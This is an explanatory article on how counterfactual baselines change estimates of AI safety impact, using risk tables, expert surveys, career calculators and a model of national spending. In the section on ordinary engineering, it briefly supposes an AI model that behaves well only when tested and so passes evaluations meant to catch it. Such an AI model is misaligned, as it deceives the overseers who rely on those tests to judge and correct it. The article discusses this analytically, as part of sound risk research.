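# Counterfactual baselines in estimates of AI safety impact

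## What is a counterfactual baseline, and how does it change an estimate of impact?

A counterfactual baseline is what an analyst assumes would have happened without an intervention, such as a grant, a company policy or a law. The intervention's impact is the outcome with it minus the outcome in the baseline. Governments and development banks use this subtraction to judge public spending and regulation. People who work on the dangers of advanced AI also rely on it whenever they claim that a safety measure lowered the chance of a catastrophe or that a proposed one would be worth the money.

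The World Bank's *Impact evaluation in practice*, a handbook on evaluating development programmes, gives the subtraction as a formula:

α = (Y | P = 1) − (Y | P = 0)

Here P is the programme, Y the outcome of interest and α the impact. If the programme is a training course and the outcome is income, α is what a trainee earns after the course minus what the same person would have earned at the same time without it. An evaluator can measure the first term but not the second, because nobody can both take the course and skip it. Evaluators therefore estimate the second term from people who didn't take the course, and the best comparison group comes from a lottery. If 1,000 people are eligible for 500 places and a random draw decides who gets in, the two groups are similar on average, so the income of those who lost the draw approximates what the winners would have earned without the course.

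There can be no such lottery for a global catastrophe, because there is only one world, and it either adopts a measure or does not. The second term has to come from a model, whether that is a formal forecast, a survey of experts or one analyst's guess. In this field the first term usually comes from a model too, since no instrument can measure a 9% chance of catastrophe. Much doubt about the alternative often remains even after someone has acted, according to an entry on *counterfactual reasoning* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources.

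In AI safety the problem turns up in three main settings:

- **Cost-effectiveness analysis.** A funder divides the cost of a grant by the percentage points of risk it removes. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its manual for appraising public spending, recommends this kind of analysis where nobody can express the benefits in money.
- **Company safety frameworks.** Since 2023, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several leading developers have voluntarily published plans for evaluating, monitoring and controlling their most advanced models. The baseline here is the danger that would exist without the new model.
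- **Compute governance.** Some governments try to steer AI development through the chips and computing power it needs. To judge an export ban on chips, an analyst has to assume how fast the targeted country would have advanced with free access to them.

### One programme, four baselines

Suppose a safety programme costs 10 million dollars, and the chance of an AI catastrophe is 9% with the programme running. The table compares that 9% with four baselines.

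| Baseline | Risk in the baseline | Points removed | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | 20% | 11 | about $0.9 million |
| Expected response | 10% | 1 | $10 million |
| Expected response, including a similar programme two years later | 9.2% | 0.2 | $50 million |
| Last year's level of risk | 8% | −1 | none: risk seems to have risen |

In a frozen-policy baseline, governments, companies and researchers keep doing what they do today, whatever happens. An expected-response baseline adds the changes they would probably make anyway, such as tightening the rules after a serious accident. In the third row, someone else would have started a similar programme two years later, so the 10 million dollars buys little more than a head start.

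The programme is the same in every row, but the cost per percentage point of risk reduction ranges from $0.9 million to $50 million. In millions of dollars, this cost is 10 / (b − 9), where b is the baseline risk in per cent, so it becomes very sensitive to the baseline as b approaches 9. Lowering the baseline from 20% to 19.2% raises the cost only from $0.91 million to $0.98 million, while lowering it from 10% to 9.2% raises the cost from $10 million to $50 million. A funder who will pay at most $5 million per point should back the programme only if the baseline is at least 11%. This 11% is the switching value, meaning the value of an assumption at which the recommended decision changes.

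Which row is right depends partly on the question. The US Environmental Protection Agency tells its analysts that they may assess several linked rules together, against a world that has none of them (EPA, 2024). By the same logic, 11 points is a fair figure for the combined effect of the programme and everyone else's responses, but not for the programme alone. In UK government terms, ten of those points are "deadweight", meaning they would have occurred without the programme, and one is "additionality".

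### Absolute and marginal risk

The 9% in the example is an absolute risk, the total that remains. Researchers who study AI models call the one-percentage-point difference between it and the 10% baseline marginal risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) defines marginal risk as the difference in risk relative to a baseline and lists several baselines that people use for a new model: human performance on the same task, the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* instead separates a pre-AI baseline, which is a world without modern AI systems (for example, one with only 2023 technology), from a post-AI baseline, which already contains the riskiest models available.

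Marginal risk can be easier to assess than absolute risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, so there is little evidence for estimating their absolute probability. Williams and colleagues explain that an analyst may still be able to tell that one situation is more dangerous than another.

Older industries nevertheless set absolute limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the American aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. An engineer can apply that limit without checking what other airlines do. When marginal risk is measured against a moving baseline, it can hide a rising total. If each of ten successive models adds half a point of risk to the one before, the total rises by five points, though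 no single release looks alarming.

Marginal risk can be much smaller than total risk even at a single moment. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* criticizes the concept of marginal risk for excusing unacceptable risks. It argues that with only three to ten leading developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A commenter used invented numbers to show that the gap can be far wider. In the example, three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building a superintelligence, an AI capable of killing everyone. Each has a 10% chance of making it safe enough, and the first to build one decides the outcome. The chance that at least one developer builds it is 99.2%, and the result is fatal nine times in ten, so the total risk is about 89%. With two developers it would be 86.4%, so the third adds 2.88 percentage points, about a thirtieth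 of the total. Each developer can truthfully report this same small number if it assumes the other two will go ahead regardless. The commenter conceded that the calculation leaves out any chance that the developers might coordinate.

### How a baseline goes wrong

The simplest mistake is to misjudge the level of risk. The UK government warns its officials that overstating the risks of "business as usual", its term for the baseline, makes action look better than it is, and that understating them makes it look worse. With AI risk, this mistake will often change both numbers in the subtraction. If AI is only half as dangerous as the analyst believed, the 10% becomes 5%, the 9% becomes 4.5%, and each percentage point of risk reduction costs 20 million dollars instead of 10 million.

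An analyst can also get the danger roughly right but forget that other people will respond to it. Business as usual includes what individuals and organisations would do to pursue their own aims, and what public bodies would do with their existing budgets. Technology also changes. According to US federal guidance quoted by the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, an analyst who assumes unchanged technology where change is likely "will over-state both the benefits and costs attributable to the regulation". If companies would have adopted a safeguard anyway, a law that requires it achieves less, but it also burdens them less. Analysts make the same mistake when they ignore replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the same work.

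The lasting benefit of averting a catastrophe this decade also depends on the background risk, which is the risk of other catastrophes later. Suppose the chance of a later catastrophe is 50% whatever the programme does. Each percentage point of risk the programme removes this decade then adds only half a point to the chance of avoiding catastrophe in both periods. An analyst who assumes a safe future overestimates the lasting benefit by a factor of two.

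The last row of the table contains a different error, which is to use the past as the counterfactual. Risk rose from 8% to 9% while the programme ran, but without the programme it would have reached 10%. EPA stresses that the baseline is a future without the rule, which may differ a good deal from present conditions. The World Bank handbook calls the before-and-after comparison a "counterfeit" estimate and illustrates it with small loans to rice farmers. Yields rise from 1,000 to 1,100 kilograms a hectare in the year the loans begin, which looks like a gain of 100. The true gain is larger if a drought that year would have reduced yields without the loans, and smaller if better weather would have raised them anyway.

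In another of the handbook's invented cases, a decision depends on the choice of baseline. A government will extend a health insurance subsidy nationwide only if it cuts yearly medical spending by at least 9 dollars per person. Households that enrolled spent 14.4 dollars before the scheme and 7.8 dollars two years later, a fall of 6.6 dollars, so by this comparison the scheme fails. Households that did not enrol spent 21.8 dollars at the later date. Compared with them, and adjusting for known differences between the groups, the saving is 9.4 dollars and the scheme passes. Neither baseline is sound, because other things changed over the two years and families who choose to enrol may differ in unmeasured ways from families who do not.

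### Predictions treated as facts

Correcting for what others will do can go too far. In effective altruism, "marginal" thinking asks what one more donor or worker should do, given everyone already working on a problem. Elmore (2025), who campaigns for a pause in AI development, complained in *EAs forgot what "marginal" means* that people in the movement had begun to declare particular futures "inevitable" and to work out the margin from there. She objects to presenting speculation as marginal thinking, though not to speculation itself. The predicted events might not happen, either because the forecast was wrong or because people stepped in to stop them. The second possibility matters most for a baseline, because an analyst whose baseline includes an unstoppable race to build AI has assumed that a campaign against the race could have no impact.

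Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, replied that this seemed to be more a disagreement about which actions do the most good than a dispute about a word. Elmore answered that using the word hides those disagreements, and that she would be content if people stated their assumptions without it. Nanda has a point, since a label doesn't make a forecast better or worse, but Elmore's request is reasonable whichever forecast turns out to be right.

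A baseline that contains only what people are doing today would bring back the frozen-policy error. EPA's baseline includes regulation that is certain to come from elsewhere, by court order for example, even before it takes effect. A response that is likely but not certain can be weighted by its probability. Suppose there is a 60% chance that others will act and bring the risk down to 10%, and a 40% chance that they will not and it stays at 20%. The programme would hold the risk at 9% either way. The expected baseline is then 14%, so the programme removes 5 percentage points at 2 million dollars each. Treating the response as certain would have given 1 point, and ignoring it would have given 11.

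### Uncertainty and distortion

Two careful analysts may put the expected-response baseline at 10% and 14% and have no evidence to decide between them. They should show that uncertainty in their estimates. In 2019, when the US government repealed a 2015 rule on which waters federal law protects, nobody knew how many states would keep to the older standard on their own. EPA therefore reported the effects of the repeal against several baselines. In its guidelines, EPA treats this as an exception for cases where no single description of the world without the rule is reasonable, and warns analysts against mixing results from different baselines.

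A baseline distorts an estimate of impact when the direction of its error could have been known in advance. Statisticians call such an estimate biased, and the World Bank handbook explains that it mixes the effect of the programme with the effect of something else. The UK government considers over-optimism about key assumptions so well established that it requires officials to adjust their figures for it. Even a funder acting in good faith will consistently overrate grants if they measure each one against the 20% baseline while expecting others to bring the risk down to 10%, and averaging over a hundred grants will not remove the error. A critic who assumes that someone else would always have done the work will consistently underrate them. A frozen-policy baseline can also understate a programme's impact. If rivals would have responded to events by racing ahead and cutting corners, holding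 their behaviour fixed makes the baseline too safe and the estimated impact too small.

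## What would happen to AI risk if nothing more were done?

The default trajectory is what an author expects to happen to AI and its risks if nobody takes the action under discussion. People who study the subject disagree widely about it. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has put the chance that AI causes human extinction below 0.01%. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, has put it at 25% within the next few decades, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Such disagreements are partly about the technology and partly about how much others will do to make it safe. A single percentage combines both judgments, and people who give a percentage often don't say how much safety work they assumed.

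### Will people react in time?

Some researchers think catastrophe is likely unless safety efforts grow sharply, because the danger will stay hidden until it is too late to act. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to warn about advanced AI, wrote in 2017 that there is "no fire alarm" for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work), meaning that no event would make it common knowledge that the time to act had come. In a 2011 debate, he described a small team in a basement whose AI learns to reprogram itself, and he expected the decisive leap to take weeks or hours. If he is right, outsiders will see nothing to regulate until it is too late, so a frozen-policy baseline will be almost the same as an expected-response baseline.

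Matthew Barnett's *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023) quotes both passages as examples of what Barnett calls "the assumption of an inattentive humanity", which he considers false. By November 2023 President Biden had signed an executive order on AI, the UK had held a safety summit and Congress had held hearings, although AI had done little harm and had barely affected the economy. Barnett thought that impressive language models had prompted most of this, rather than any special push by effective altruists. He expected AI to improve visibly over years, giving researchers time to demonstrate failures and governments time to tighten the rules. He gave a 60–90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models.

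The level of AI risk if nothing more were done depends heavily on how the public would react to an early AI disaster. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, imagined an AI-designed virus that kills about 1,000 people and drops out of the news as fast as an oil spill. Stefan Schubert objected that people understand oil spills and would be far more frightened by harm from a new technology that grows more powerful every year. An actual disaster will probably test these views. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert saw a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050.

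Events since 2023 partly support Barnett. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but in June 2026 his administration temporarily suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The median expert in the same survey gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some panellists expected such a restriction later, because companies that hold back voluntarily give governments less reason to step in.

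Barnett conceded that the world could respond aggressively to AI risk but with badly designed rules that hardly change the chance of extinction. His example of a law that went wrong is the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which banned people from bypassing digital locks even where they infringed no copyright, and which some critics blame for discouraging research on cryptography. An expected-response baseline therefore needs to estimate both whether people will act and how much their action will reduce the risk. Barnett advised effective altruists to worry less about whether regulation would happen and more about its quality.

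Competition is another reason to doubt that visible danger would be enough to produce restraint. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that governments built nuclear weapons despite knowing how destructive they were, and that some planners counted mutual destruction as an advantage. He also feared that the evidence about AI would stay ambiguous. If some developers think the risk is 50%, some 20% and some 2%, those who think it is 2% will go ahead, so the pace will depend on the most optimistic developer.

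### Would ordinary engineering be enough?

A baseline can also be safe because alignment, or getting AI systems to act as their developers and users intend, turns out to be manageable. *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* gives an argument for optimism. Judging work is usually easier than doing it, so people should be able to tell when an AI slightly smarter than themselves is behaving badly, and they can then reward good behaviour in training. Once they have aligned that model, it can help them judge and train a smarter one, and the process might continue indefinitely. Developers have commercial reasons to do much of this, since customers don't want a product that works against them. If the argument holds, the baseline already contains most of the safety work that matters, and an outside funder can add little.

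The first step is the weakest, because a model that behaves well only when tested would pass, and its developers would then rely on it to judge its successor. When Barnett asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, which policies he still did not expect governments to adopt, Habryka named evaluations that such a model could not fool. Barnett thought regulators would adapt as evidence of deception built up. He was less confident about value drift, a gradual change in what future AIs value, and suggested that it might go unsolved by default.

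Some specialists have become more worried. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. He now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). His change of mind matters because he used to be one of the best-informed optimists, although it doesn't refute the step-by-step argument.

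### Is it too early to worry?

A further group thinks that powerful AI is too distant for any of this to be urgent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert estimated that AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation in 2050, assuming that it happens this century. If that is right, researchers will do a great deal of safety work before the danger arrives, whether or not a particular funder pays for more of it today. In 2020, Ord accepted a version of this point, that the same amount of work might achieve more once researchers know what form advanced AI will take.

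Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), also questioned the urgency but did not recommend waiting. They wanted institutions that reduce harm from existing AI and can deal with new risks as people learn more about them. Building such institutions would also change the default trajectory, even if their supporters never mention extinction.

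Forecasts that advanced AI is far off have a poor recent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it the most. How fast AI would advance is a separate question from how dangerous it would be, and a later arrival lowers the urgency of safety work more than it lowers the eventual risk.

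### What the published figures include

Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* is unusually clear about the response its estimates assume. He puts the risk of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next hundred years at 10%. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which can happen without everyone dying. In an interview, he split the 10% into a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that, if they do, they lose control of their future.

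Ord's figures are forecasts of what will actually happen, including the efforts he expects people to make as the risks grow. He writes that they would have been "substantially higher" if he had assumed business as usual, with no increase in concern or resources. He compares the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which he thinks humanity will remove before pulling the trigger. One bullet in six chambers matches his estimate of one in six for all existential risks together. Two bullets would make it one in three, so the response he expects halves the total risk.

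Ord gives no business-as-usual figure for AI alone. If the same halving applied to AI, his 10% would correspond to about 20% without a further response, but he may expect people to work harder on some risks than on others. He reportedly prefers unconditional estimates because conditions such as "business as usual" are usually unclear, but liked the more definite idea of estimating the risk if longtermists (people who give special weight to humanity's long-term future) took no action.

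Ord also warns that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out that he doesn't define "unaligned AI". His 10% might cover only systems that seize power against their makers' wishes, or it might also cover systems that obey a malicious owner. An analyst who wants to use the number for a programme against misuse needs to know whether it includes the second kind.

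In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he personally thought the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was "greater than 10%". He explained that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to find one (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). He called the risk from existing models low (ZMINA, *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%*, 2026), so the estimate depends on what developers build next and how they behave. The reported statement doesn't make clear whether he was allowing for ten more years of safety research or for government intervention, which is as serious a problem for someone choosing a baseline as the estimate's imprecision. In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economist Tim Harford mocked the habit of making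 up a number for such a complicated question.

Larger surveys make some assumptions explicit. The Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about the risk that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. If AI progress up to 2030 is slow, leaving AI a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert puts the risk at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, the figures are 5% and 10%.

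The two scenarios fix how capable AI becomes by 2030, but the forecasters had to judge how people would respond. In their written reasons, some expected smaller disasters to trigger protective rules before any catastrophe reached the 10% threshold, and others did not. Many agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. The gap between 2% and 10% therefore reflects both more capable AI and a weaker response to it.

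In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to judge 24 kinds of AI risk in two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments keep their existing practices but add no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Catastrophic outcomes included more than a million deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2030. The survey was a Delphi study, run in late 2025, in which participants see each other's anonymous answers and can revise their own over several rounds.

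For dangerous AI capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, the experts' average estimate of the probability of catastrophe was 21.5% under business as usual and 12% with mitigations. For misalignment, the figures were 17% and 9%. Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations only briefly, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. The 9.5-point difference for dangerous capabilities is therefore an average over whatever policies the experts imagined and doesn't estimate the effect of any particular one.

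The first scenario is a frozen-policy baseline and the second describes a response that may never happen, so neither is a forecast. An expected-response baseline lies between them, at (21.5 − 9.5p)%, where p is the probability that the mitigations happen anyway. If p is 60%, the baseline is 15.8%, and a campaign that made the mitigations certain would reduce the risk by 3.8 percentage points instead of 9.5. The survey did not include a question about p, so anyone using its results this way has to estimate it separately.

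The table sets these figures side by side. The outcomes and periods differ so much that nobody should average them.

| Source | Outcome | Period | Probability | Response assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | Next 100 years | 10% | The response he expects |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Next decade | Over 10% | Not stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026, median expert | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid progress | Left to each forecaster |
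| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025, average expert | Over a million deaths, or comparable harm, from dangerous capabilities | By 2030 | 21.5% or 12% | No new measures, or cost-effective ones |

### Three numbers for biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute used a more informative design in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study of biological weapons and large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. In the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that in 2028 people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. They gave an unconditional estimate, then one that assumed AI had acquired a particular capability, and then one that assumed both that capability and a set of safeguards.

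The median expert's initial estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% on the further assumption that AI companies had protected their models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) and that the law required companies selling synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. In the institute's fuller description of the scenario, frontier models would also have to be proprietary, so that nobody could download one and remove its protections.

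Without the new safeguards, the capability raises the risk from 0.3% to 1.25%, an increase of 0.95 percentage points. Once the capability exists, the safeguards lower the risk by 0.85 points to 0.4%, which is 0.1 points above where it started. Someone who saw only the first and last numbers might conclude that the safeguards had achieved nothing, since the risk rose slightly while they were in force. This is the same before-and-after mistake as with the rice farmers' loans.

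The study's better-known figure of 1.5% is the median expert's estimate for a different scenario, in which AI matches a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The experts did not estimate the effect of safeguards in that scenario, so subtracting 0.4% from 1.5% would overstate what the safeguards achieve.

Even the 0.3% isn't strictly the risk without the capability, because it is an unconditional forecast that includes whatever chance each expert gave to AI becoming more dangerous before 2028. That chance was probably small, as most participants didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. But the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model could already do so in April 2025, within months of the survey.

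This makes 0.3% doubtful as an estimate of the current risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is now 1.5%. The troubleshooting test measures knowledge, and a would-be attacker also needs practical skill. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* covers a randomised trial of whether access to language models helps people with laboratory work. After seeing the trial's results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028.

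### Counting mitigation twice

People most often misuse these figures by treating an estimate that already allows for future safety work as the risk if nobody acts. Let r be the risk without any response, and m the share of that risk that the expected response removes. A forecaster who allows for the response will publish r(1 − m). An analyst who mistakes this for r and then applies the response counts it twice and gets r(1 − m)².

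Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 20% without a response and that the response will halve it, and so publishes 10%. An analyst who halves that figure again will report that safety work removes 5 points and leaves 5%. On the forecaster's view, it removes 10 points and leaves 10%. The mistake understates both the remaining risk and the value of the combined safety effort. The error grows with the share of risk the response removes. If the published figure is 10%, the analyst will end up with 9% when the response removes a tenth of the original risk, and 2% when it removes four-fifths.

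An estimate like Ord's can still be the right baseline for a new programme if it adds to the efforts the forecaster expected, but not for a grant that keeps an existing safety team running. A forecaster who assumed that the team would carry on has already counted its work, so 10% is the risk with the grant. The grant's impact is how far the risk would rise above 10% if the team closed, which may be more or less than any reduction the team promises in its application.

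This could easily happen with Hubinger's estimate, because he leads one of the teams whose future work the number might already take into account. If it does, a donor who credits his team with lowering the risk from 10% counts the team's contribution twice. An analyst would make the same mistake with the biological figures by starting from 0.4% and subtracting the benefit of screening DNA orders, because the experts gave that figure on the assumption that the law already required screening.

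## How strongly do cost-effectiveness figures depend on the assumed level of risk?

Most estimates of the value of AI safety work come from one chain of multiplication. The analyst takes the risk of catastrophe without the work, multiplies it by the share of that risk the work would remove and by what is at stake, and divides by the cost:

benefit per dollar = (b × f × V) / C

Suppose the baseline risk b is 10%, the share f is 1%, the stakes V are the lives of 8 billion people and the cost C is $100 million. The work removes 0.1 percentage points of risk, which saves 8 million lives on average, at $12.50 each. If the baseline risk is 1%, saving a life costs $125.

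The benefit is proportional to b, so an analyst who overstates the risk tenfold overstates the benefit tenfold. In the earlier example of the $10 million programme, small errors in the assumed risk distorted the benefit more, because the risk with the programme stayed at 9%. The chain holds f fixed instead, but nobody has measured f for work against an AI catastrophe, and it may depend on how dangerous the world is.

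### Three models of one intervention

People who agree that a $100 million intervention would lower a 50% risk by 2.5 percentage points can still disagree about what it would do if the risk were 5% or 95%.

The intervention might remove 5% of the existing risk, remove 2.5 percentage points whatever the risk is, or lower the log-odds of catastrophe by 0.1. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), so a 95% risk has odds of 19 to 1 and a 50% risk has even odds. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is 2.94 at 95%, 0 at 50% and −2.94 at 5%. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) explains that this scale stretches out probabilities near zero and one. Going from 95% to 99% raises the log-odds by about as much as going from 50% to 84%.

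| Baseline risk | Removes 5% of the risk | Lowers log-odds by 0.1 | Removes 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 points, $400 million per point | 0.45 points, $220 million per point | 2.5 points, $40 million per point |
| 50% | 2.5 points, $40 million per point | 2.5 points, $40 million per point | 2.5 points, $40 million per point |
| 95% | 4.75 points, $21 million per point | 0.5 points, $200 million per point | 2.5 points, $40 million per point |

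At a baseline risk of 95%, the cost per percentage point of risk reduction differs almost tenfold between the proportional and log-odds models, even when both are set to give the intervention the same effect at a baseline of 50%.

The proportional model suits a safeguard that blocks a fixed fraction of disasters, provided that more than one attempt is unlikely. If one group might try to release an engineered virus, and screening DNA orders would stop it one time in twenty, screening removes 5% of the risk. The model fails when many groups are trying and the risk is high as a result. Suppose the number of successful attacks is random and averages three, which makes the chance of at least one about 95%. Stopping one attack in twenty then lowers the risk by only 0.8 percentage points, because any one of the remaining attacks would be enough to cause a disaster.

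Log-odds are a suitable measure of risk when the threshold for success is unknown. Suppose AI alignment succeeds only if the quality of the research exceeds a threshold T, and our uncertainty about that quality follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with mean q and spread s. The log-odds of failure are then (T − q) / s, so extra research that raises q by a tenth of s lowers them by 0.1 wherever the threshold lies. But this research will rarely change the outcome if T is far above q, because it will rarely be enough, or if T is far below q, because it will rarely be needed.

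Some alignment researchers like to measure contributions in log-odds because optimists and pessimists can then agree on the size of a contribution. If a breakthrough halves the odds of catastrophe, an optimist's estimate of the risk falls from 20% to 11% and a pessimist's from 99% to 98%. They still disagree about the breakthrough's value, because the risk falls by about nine percentage points for the optimist and one for the pessimist. A funder comparing safety research with malaria nets has to convert log-odds back into percentage points, which requires a baseline level of risk.

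The models also have opposite implications for pessimists. Safety work is most valuable when catastrophe is nearly certain under the proportional model, but when the risk is near 50% under the log-odds model. The latter matches the view in *Success without dignity* that marginal effort matters most when things "could really go lots of different ways". For alignment research, the log-odds model is more plausible at high risk, because a world that is 95% likely to fail probably has several unsolved problems, and solving one would seldom be enough. The choice of model matters less at low risk, where a fixed fall in log-odds is close to a fixed proportional cut in risk.

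### What is one career worth?

In 2026 a university student published a calculator on the Effective Altruism Forum for the value of becoming an AI safety researcher. It put the default risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.75% and assumed that each doubling of the world's total safety research would remove 5% of that risk. A new graduate with 3.6 working years before the arrival of artificial general intelligence would add the equivalent of 1.7 researcher-years to a total of about 15,000. After adjusting for replaceability and future generations, the calculator valued the career as equal to donating $5.1 million a year to charities recommended by GiveWell, which estimates how cheaply charities save lives in poor countries.

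The student attributed the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters. A member of the group pointed out that its 2022 estimate was 25%. The student, who had used an AI model to help find sources, could not say where the 0.75% figure came from. In May 2026 the student added a warning that other inputs were probably wrong too, and endorsed the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions about AI imply.

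The correction multiplies the baseline by 33. Since the calculator's output is proportional to the risk, the correction would raise the value of the career from $5.1 million to roughly $170 million a year. The student had also tried 0.38%, an estimate from a tournament of superforecasters, and got about $2.5 million. The result therefore varies almost seventyfold across forecasters' published figures, without counting uncertainty about the 5% per doubling, for which the student had found no empirical basis.

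The baseline also affects the value of the donations that the career is compared with. Saving a child from malaria adds fewer years of life if an AI catastrophe follows soon afterwards, and makes less difference if advanced AI would have ended malaria anyway. The calculator therefore counted a donation to GiveWell's charities at 74% of its face value, mostly because advanced AI might end malaria anyway. The chance of catastrophe hardly matters to this comparison at a risk of 0.75%, but at 25% it would make safety work look even better relative to global health.

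### Average and marginal impact

An earlier career model, posted on the same forum in 2022, estimated the chance that the whole field of alignment research would avert a disaster and divided it by the number of researchers. A commenter objected that this gives the average impact per researcher, while someone choosing a career needs to know the impact of adding one more person. If 1,000 people have a 10% chance of averting disaster, the average is 0.01 percentage points each. But if the first 500 would already have an 8% chance, each of the other 500 adds only 0.004 points. The model's author accepted the objection and added a correction. The baseline for the average is a world with no field at all, while the baseline for the marginal figure is a field one person smaller.

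*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* shows how large the difference can be. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. The post models the field, which it puts at 350 people, in three ways:

- **Diminishing returns.** Risk falls with the logarithm of the workforce, and would fall by 20 points in total if the field reached its ideal size. One more person averts 49 microdooms.
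- **Unequal talent.** The existing field has already lowered the risk by 10 points, and a tenth of its members are responsible for 90% of that. The mean is 286 microdooms per person, but the person in the middle of the distribution averts only 31.
- **Steady growth.** Expanding from 350 people to 10,000 lowers the risk by 10 points, and every recruit contributes equally. One more person averts 10 microdooms.

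The 286 is an average, 10 points divided by 350 people. The 49 is a marginal figure, which the logarithmic model reproduces if the ideal workforce is 100,000. Under that assumption, the existing 350 people also account for about 10 points in the logarithmic model. The two models therefore give about the same estimate of what the field has achieved so far, but their estimates of what a recruit would add differ nearly sixfold. Of the two figures, 49 is the better guide for someone deciding whether to join.

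Diminishing returns aren't certain either. Another commenter on the 2022 model argued that a brilliant researcher might achieve little alone but a great deal in a large organisation, in which case returns would rise before they fell.

All three microdoom models use absolute reductions, so the baseline risk isn't an input, but the post warns that they assume it is above 20%. An ideal workforce couldn't remove 20 percentage points from a 5% risk. If the risk were 25%, removing 20 points would mean eliminating four-fifths of the danger, which is a much bolder claim than removing 20 points from a 90% risk.

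### How much should a country spend?

The economist Charles Jones applies the chain to a whole economy in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the $10 million that US agencies typically use as the value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. How much of this a country should spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk.

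In Jones's main case, the risk of extinction over ten years is 1% if nobody acts to reduce it. Unlimited spending could eliminate half of that risk. Spending one year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it, lowering the risk to 0.75%. The model counts only people alive today.

With these parameters, and with b as the baseline risk in per cent, the best share of GDP to spend each year, s, satisfies

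e^(6.93s) = 4.23 × b × (1 − s)²

The left side rises with s because each further dollar removes less risk than the one before, while the right side falls because people value their remaining income more as they give up more. Jones reports the solutions for 0.5%, 1% and 2%. The other rows come from solving the same equation with only the baseline risk changed.

| Risk if nobody acts | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
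|---|---|
| 0.24% or less | 0 |
| 0.38% | 5.3% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |
| 5% | 32.6% |
| 10% | 39.5% |

Recommended spending is very sensitive to the baseline risk below 1%, but much less so above it. Above 1%, a tenfold increase in the risk multiplies recommended spending by only 2.5. At 0.24%, the first dollar is no longer worth spending, so a forecaster who moves from 0.38% to 0.2% should go from recommending about a twentieth of GDP to recommending nothing.

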